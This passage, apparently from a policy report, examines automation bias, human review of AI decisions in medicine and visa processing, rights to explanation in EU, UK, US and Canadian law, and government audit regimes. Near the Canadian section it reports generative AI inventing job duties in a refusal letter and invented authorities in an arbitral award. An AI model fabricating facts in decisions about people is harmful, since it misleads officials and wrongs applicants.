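*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far doctors defer to a machine that is wrong. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

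The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last row applies these percentages to the 40 mammograms. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
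| Right when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Right when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Errors in 40 mammograms | 15.3 | 14.3 | 11.5 |

Radiologists in the two less experienced groups corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions and overturned five or six of the 28 correct ones, so on average they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

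These figures do not give the error rate of a real screening programme, because clinics would probably not keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks, some of which wrongly identified harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

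Experience seems to help in both studies, but it may help less outside medicine. Radiologists often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but visa officers get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse, so they could work for 20 years without learning when to distrust a "high risk" label.

### Radiologists who underuse good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found nearly the opposite problem. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI model's estimated probabilities, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

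The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the model did not. The researchers calculate that an ideal combination of the two would have had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone.

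The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the model gave an abnormality a very low probability. They did harm when the model gave an intermediate probability, and also when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the model had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers' best-fitting formula is approximately

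log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.88 × log-odds before

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. The AI evidence is the amount by which the model's prediction, taken alone, would shift the log-odds.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the model detects the same shadow and also gives 30%. If the model has detected nothing else, she should stay at 30%. If she treated its estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would go up to 62%. The formula gives about 40%, because underweighting the model reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

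The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a single suggested category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while those in Agarwal's saw probabilities. In both experiments, the radiologists were poor at judging when to follow the software.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

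The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
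| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review is least reliable where the software is much better than the reviewer. An agency may not know how its software compares with its reviewers, because few agencies have tested both on the same cases.

According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the pooled experiments, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference, which offers little support for the first two ideas.

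The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the gains. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so an independent audit could change the figures.

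Studies of doctors who receive advice from language models are less conclusive. In the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, clinicians often did not follow good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the opposite concern, that fluent and confident language could make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

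Reviewers may also become worse at spotting errors after relying on software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of them before being exposed to AI and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reports.

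The study was retrospective, and nobody assigned the examinations at random. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. Other changes at the centres over the same period could also have contributed.

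A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
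| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations but the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might be temporary.

But the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise to about 31%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden any harm from the software. Asylum caseworkers who mostly read summaries could also get out of practice at finding a correction in a 50-page transcript, but colonoscopy is too different a task to show whether they do.

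### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review can make bad systems easier to adopt. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some tell officials to keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" review without defining it. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool had recommended for release.

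If reviewers miss most errors, requiring review gives false reassurance. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Green's example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court was concerned about errors and bias in the COMPAS risk score but still let judges use it in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that if officials would often have to overrule a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He adds that oversight rules shift the blame from the managers who chose the software to front-line staff who have little power over it.

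Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers' poor average performance is weak evidence of how they handle exceptional cases. No model of nursing-home stays will have data showing that the daughter who was going to look after a patient has just broken her leg, but a nurse who hears this can stop the discharge. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The person affected by a decision can also hold a named official responsible for it.

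The argument about exceptional cases is convincing when the reviewer has information the software did not use, and the value of clinical histories in Agarwal's experiment supports it. It does not justify relying on an official who sees only what the software used. The argument about responsibility is weaker. It is fair to hold a caseworker responsible for failing to read a transcript, but not for a summary tool that regularly omits corrections, because she can't test the tool or switch it off. The managers who can do both should be held responsible for how often the reviewed decisions are wrong.

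Green would not abolish review. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that the form of review they propose works.

### Designing a review that can be tested

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the system's output, so that it cannot shape their first impression. There is little direct evidence that this improves decisions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven clinical studies in which the experts judged first, but it is not a controlled test of that order. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists read the X-rays without AI and then again with it, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected accuracy.

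A better reason for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's output is that it leaves a record of their opinions before and after they see it. Once the right answer is known, an agency can count how often the output changed a right opinion to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. Judging first takes longer, so the agency could require it in a random tenth of cases.

Sampling can find the errors that reviewers let through. In the example at the start of this section, the 925 accepted recommendations include 70 wrong ones. If independent assessors reassessed a random 300 of these cases, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision, they would find about 23 errors. They should also reassess all 75 overrides, of which 45 were mistakes. These 375 extra assessments would show the agency that its reviewers were adding errors. Appeals would not reveal this, because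 people rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour.

IPIC asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree, which makes agreeing quicker. Reasons for accepting an output can also show whether somebody checked it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a mammogram's category after seeing AI output said they had noticed something they had missed, while others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reviewers will soon fill a compulsory text box with stock phrases, however, so the form should require a specific fact and where it appears in the file.

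Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring. But to know whether the radiologists' judgement had improved, a hospital would have to establish which of the disputed findings were real clots.

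The rates also varied widely, with some radiologists rejecting half of the positive findings and others almost none. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that it is really making the decision. An agency could use differences in these rates to choose whose decisions to sample, but it should not set a target rate, because two reviewers who each overturn 75 of the 1,000 recommendations can have opposite effects. If 60 of the overrides are right, errors fall from 100 to 55, and if only 30 are right, they rise to 115.

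An agency could also divide the cases instead of asking a person to check every output. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should have only one reader, either the radiologist or the AI, with the AI taking those on which it is confident. Experiments on dividing work are still scarce. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain over the better of the two working alone was not significant. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the comparison cannot show that the division caused them.

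WISeR and Canada's visa triage already divide cases between software and staff, letting the software approve some cases but refuse none. To choose the right cases for the software, an agency would have to test its staff and its model on the same cases.

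## The legal duty to give reasons

However an agency divides cases between software and staff, it will wrongly refuse some people, who then have to contest the decision. That is hard to do if they are not given reasons. Elena Marku, the invented visa applicant whom software labelled "high risk", could not dispute the weight it gave to her city because nobody told her about it.

Courts also need reasons, because a judge who reviews a visa refusal usually decides whether the officer acted lawfully, not whether the applicant deserves a visa, and cannot check the officer's reasoning without seeing it. Having to write reasons may also make officers more careful, since an officer who tries to explain a refusal may find that the evidence does not support it. Software weakens that effect if it supplies ready-made reasons.

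A justification can still leave out what caused the decision. Marku's officer could write a defensible refusal based on her job and savings even if he would have approved the same file without the label. Much of the legal argument about software concerns whether she is entitled to be told about the label too.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits software from making decisions about people on its own if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. When software makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both rules seem easy to avoid, because an organisation only has to add a person at the end of the process.

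The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it lacked the information.

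The court held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it said, there would be "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the judges relied on the German court's description that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. They did not investigate how lenders behave.

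Marku's case is less clear. Her authority flagged 1,140 files. If officers refused 1,080 of them (95%), the score would look much like SCHUFA's, though officers might have refused the same people without the score. If they refused 400 (35%), it would be hard to say the score determined the result. Marku does not have these figures, so she would have to ask a regulator or court to get them from the authority before she knew whether she had a right to an explanation. Her authority both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it could argue that the court's concern about a gap between two organisations does not apply.

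### What an EU explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing, and the company explained only that it had given certain personal facts "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate, and a second court asked the EU judges what a proper explanation would include.

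In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, meaning one that says how far different personal data would have changed the result. Marku could learn from such an explanation that her city had put her over the threshold.

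An explanation can also be false, as the Austrian customer had reason to suspect. The court's expert therefore wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check whether it had applied the same rule to everyone. Those scores are personal data, and the company said its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the company must give disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied such requests when they would reveal trade secrets.

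This is a sensible compromise, but it assumes that a regulator or judge has the time and expertise to test a scoring model, and that somebody can explain the model. In a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, the same court had ruled out self-learning systems, partly because it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a particular passenger.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

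Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids the argument over whether software acted alone. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. For the uses in earlier sections, the position is roughly this:

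| Use | High-risk? | Covered by Article 86? | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing of car and home insurance | No | No | – |
| Public authorities' decisions on who qualifies for healthcare | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing migration risk; examining visa, asylum and residence applications | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
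| Medical devices that need outside certification, such as many image readers | Yes | No | 2 August 2028 |

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which include documentation, testing and human oversight. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. Others could respond that Article 86 depends on a classification that the postponement also affects.

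The list has some odd gaps. It might not cover a private health insurer that used a program like nH Predict to end someone's nursing care, because refusing a claim is not obviously "risk assessment and pricing". If a certified device misread a woman's mammogram, she would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although she might have one under other laws.

The Act also covers only "AI systems", and excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. A European equivalent of IPIC, the British system that lists migrants for enforcement, could therefore fall outside it. Marku's system might too, because European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression, the method behind her score, from the definition. An applicant's right to an explanation could depend on which statistical method the authority chose, even if the officer saw the same label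 on the screen.

### Britain's new rule on automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser provisions, in force since February 2026. Organisations that let software alone make serious decisions may now rely on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, instead of only the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

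The new law also defines a decision by software alone as one with no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. This could help people whose cases an official merely signs off. A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would surely not meet the standard. Marku's officer had ten minutes and looked at her job and savings, so he probably would meet it. Marku would then have none of the safeguards, even if the label had made him look for a reason to refuse her.

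British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it. Marku could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include her score. But an exemption in British law lets the Home Office withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The department must decide this case by case. It could argue, as it did about IPIC, that applicants would use the information to manipulate the system.

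### Home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, though specific rules cover some areas, such as Medicare coverage decisions. The main general protection against a state is the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which the state cannot cut somebody's existing benefit without giving them adequate notice and a fair chance to object.

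This guarantee became an issue in Idaho when the state changed how it set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a spreadsheet used statistical weights to convert them into a yearly budget. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret.

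In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, recipients and the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho won an order that barred the state from cutting budgets until it sent adequate notices. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015. The recipients had also obtained the formula and its underlying data. Their experts found that the state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or unreliable, then built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the formula itself was arbitrary enough to violate due process. He ordered the state to correct it, test it regularly, and improve its notices and appeals.

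In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. From 2016, they entered the answers to a long questionnaire into software that put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. When recipients asked why, nurses could tell them only that the computer had decided. The resulting lawsuits revealed that the software did not account properly for cerebral palsy or diabetes.

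In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula. A trial judge barred it permanently in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The state could have fixed this by consulting people and then adopting the same formula. The Idaho ruling helped recipients more, because it required notices they could act on and a tool that worked.

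### Canadian visa refusals prepared with software

Canadian courts have decided far more cases about software in visa decisions. Most involve Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that offers officers standard wording for refusals. The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, was told by letter only that the officer was not satisfied he would leave, given the purpose of his visit. The actual reasons, such as speculative revenue forecasts, were in the officer's notes, which applicants have to request.

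Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had helped produce the refusal, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the government explained how the software affected results. Justice Brown replied that an officer had made the decision, and that a court must judge whether it was reasonable "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the immigration department says its Chinook software contains no AI.

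His approach works well when the mistake appears in the written reasons, but badly when software influences which applicants an officer distrusts. The officer can then write sound reasons for refusing those applicants while approving similar people whom the software did not flag. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) points out that applicants must prove that the technology affected their case but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

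In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court reviewed an officer's refusal to give Fatemah Mehrara a study permit. She wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production business in Iran. The officer thought she might not go home because her son was coming with her, and could not see how the course fitted her career. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with the fact that Mehrara's husband was staying in Iran, or with her detailed explanation of the purpose of the course.

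Mehrara also wanted the court to see the Chinook spreadsheet, the officer's working notes and any risk indicators, which are warnings based on patterns in past applications. The department deletes this material every day. Justice Battista decided that the court did not need it because the error was plain from the reasons and the file showed that no risk indicator had applied. He considered the passing thoughts recorded in an officer's working notes "only marginally relevant" to whether the final reasons are sound. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how much an applicant can learn about the technology as "not much at all".

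However, he left the question open for other cases, warning that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete where a risk indicator was present. A case with a risk indicator would be much closer to Marku's. But the department could not produce a deleted spreadsheet even if a court ordered it to, so the warning will help applicants only if the department starts keeping the records.

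### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

Since *Mehrara*, judges have continued to reject general complaints about Chinook. In the Federal Court case *Juarez Lopez v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the officer's reasons and the note that Chinook had been used had the same time stamp. The applicant's lawyers suggested that nobody had really considered her application. Justice Grammond replied that the time stamp did not show how long the officer had spent on it. That is correct, but only the department could know how long the officer had the file open, and courts presume that officers have considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that the court also rejected a claim of "mass refusal" in *Kamyab* in January 2026.

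Applicants do better when they challenge the reasons themselves. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two 2023 cases in which judges set aside refusals prepared with Chinook. In *Safarian*, the reasons were illogical, though the stock wording was not improper in itself. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to the applicant's study plan, and the judge observed that a tool that gives officers a shortened view of an application can make the decision unreasonable.

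The government cannot defend a decision in court with reasons the officer did not give. In the Federal Court's *Akbar Pour Shandiz v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), a restaurant manager was to be promoted if she completed a business degree in Canada. The officer who refused her application objected that her employer's letter lacked detail, but ignored her six-page study plan. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said the plan was too vague. Justice Thorne agreed that this could have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to supply it for him. This rule keeps lawyers from inventing a justification after a refusal, but it does not stop an officer from having a language model draft one before signing the decision.

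A case reported in March 2026 suggests that this is already a practical problem. A McMaster University researcher trained in immunology was refused permanent residence in a letter that listed assembling robots and working with electronics among her job duties. According to *Канада отказала научной сотруднице в виде на жительство* (Минфин, 2026), which relays a report by The Star, generative AI had invented these duties. Canada's immigration department says that officers check AI-generated drafts. The researcher could see that the reasons were false because the letter described the duties in detail, whereas a standard sentence about insufficient experience would have hidden the mistake.

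Invented legal authorities are also easy to expose once somebody looks them up. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a judge had faulted a decision against a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A citation to a nonexistent source does not prove that the adjudicator used a language model. In a Quebec dispute over a healthcare contract, though, a judge did find that an arbitrator had handed his task to AI. Every authority in the arbitrator's legal reasoning was invented or misattributed, and the judge annulled the award, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*. A visa applicant could make the same argument if the reasons contained such obvious signs, but a time stamp would hardly support it.

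An applicant who wins in court usually gets only a new decision by another officer. Akbar Pour Shandiz received her first refusal in January 2024, and the court ordered a third decision in February 2026. A lawyer told CJME about an Afghan refugee whose second refusal copied the reasons that had already failed in court.

### One refusal under four legal systems

Suppose Marku had received the same refusal, from the same software, in each place. The table shows what she could expect to learn if she asked for everything the law allows:

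| | The officer's reasons | That software flagged her | That her city raised her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if her score counts as a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU, if it does not | Yes | Probably, from her personal data | Perhaps, under Article 86 |
| Britain | Yes | Perhaps, unless the immigration exemption applies | Probably not |
| United States | Little beyond the legal ground | No | No |
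| Canada | Yes, in the officer's notes | Probably, if the notes record it | Probably not |

In the EU, a consulate has to state its grounds on a standard form, from which Marku would learn little more than that the consulate doubted she would leave. She would learn more by using her right to access her personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges treated a credit profile as personal data that the customer could obtain. By the same logic, Marku could ask for her score even if it did not count as a decision, although EU law lets governments restrict access for certain public purposes.

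The American result is the worst, despite the victories in Idaho and Arkansas. The recipients who won those cases already had a benefit, but a foreigner abroad has no constitutional right to a visa. A consular officer would normally cite the law that presumes visitors intend to stay, and courts almost never review such refusals. Federal law also keeps visa records confidential.

In Canada, Marku would get the officer's comments about her job and savings. If the officer had ignored evidence that she owned a home, for example, she might well win. She would probably lose if he had dealt properly with everything she sent, even if he had approved people with similar jobs and savings whom the software had not flagged. To prove he had approved them, she would need their files too.

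She would not normally learn how often the "high risk" label is wrong under any of these systems, because a right to an explanation covers only her own case. Idaho's recipients learned how poor their formula's data was because they sued together, hired experts and had a judge who could order the state to hand over its records. She is unlikely to do the same over a three-week visit to her sister.

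## How authorities test, register and withdraw systems

Unlike Elena Marku, the visa authority can measure how well its software works, because it holds thousands of files. It can also refuse to buy a system, limit its use or switch it off. It can do all this without understanding every weight in the model, provided it collects the right records and somebody is willing to act on them.

### Before the contract

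An authority has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. If the contract does not include past scores, notice of updates and the right to run tests, the authority may have to pay for them later or do without. Medicare, for example, can audit samples of the WISeR companies' decisions.

A welfare office that wants software to pick out claims for review could give each bidder 2,000 old claims, withhold the reviewers' findings, and count each product's mistakes. The office would learn how accurate each product was on those claims without seeing any code, but not how its own staff would respond to the scores or whether next year's claims will resemble the old ones. If past reviewers were too suspicious of some claimants, the test would also favour the product that best imitated those reviewers.

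### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Departments answer them at the design stage and again before launch, then publish the final result.

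The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine the system's level. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it first deducts 15% from its risk points. Each level adds duties to those below it:

| Level | Score | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Test the system, monitor results, offer a way to challenge decisions |
| II | 26–50% | Obtain an expert review and tell people about the automation |
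| III | 51–75% | Have a person make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Obtain further expert review and the Treasury Board's approval |

A system with 92 risk points scores 54%, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 points for safeguards, the deduction lowers the score to 46%, or Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 points, the system would stay in Level III.

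The instructions for unknown answers are a more serious weakness. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for questions about risks, where a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower level and fewer duties.

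The score also depends on how officials weighted the questions, which they did by judging each question's significance relative to the others, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A department can complete the questionnaire without having measured any errors. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment-insurance work lists a risk score of 30, which puts the model in Level I. The department did not have to obtain an expert review or notify claimants. Outsiders can read the department's answers but cannot check most of them.

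### American rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies have to test their AI systems as well as answer questions. Vought (2025), as head of the White House budget office, set out the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists allocating care in public insurance among the examples, which would seem to cover WISeR.

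Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. If the agency cannot see the code or data, it must test in other ways, such as sending cases to the software and recording the results.

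These requirements are sensible but leave gaps. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, although such rules can keep somebody in detention. An agency could also argue that a score that only moves a file up the queue is not a principal basis for the decision. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

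Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the position later that month:

| Department or agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
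| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security; Health and Human Services | Had published no updated inventory |

An agency can have legitimate reasons to reclassify a use. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products, which may well play no part in decisions about people. The last row is more worrying because those two departments run ICE and Medicare. Homeland Security had limited staff during a partial government shutdown, but agencies had known the deadline for a year. Even the completed fields show only that an agency says it ran a test, and a reader would need the results to judge whether the system passed.

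### Clearing and updating medical software

Regulators check medical devices before they are sold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears almost all AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company whose software marks bleeding on brain scans might run it on several hundred old scans, compare the results with radiologists' readings and show that it performs about as well as an earlier product.

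The FDA can judge that comparison without knowing what each weight does. But old scans cannot show whether radiologists will notice the software's mistakes or whether patients will do better. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 903 devices and found that only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of these, 41 had a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, and 12 had a randomised one. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing a product usually has only the summary.

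Problems often appear soon after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices had been recalled 182 times in total, with about 43% of the recalls within a year of authorisation. A recall may mean a software correction, so these devices did not necessarily leave the market.

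A company that retrains its model has in effect made a new one, and it must normally apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry.

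For the brain-scan software, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the new version finds at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If it passes, the company can release it without another application. Hospitals get improvements sooner, but the FDA approves the test before the new model exists. If the company reuses the same scans for every update, it may gradually tune its model to them, so it needs fresh scans.

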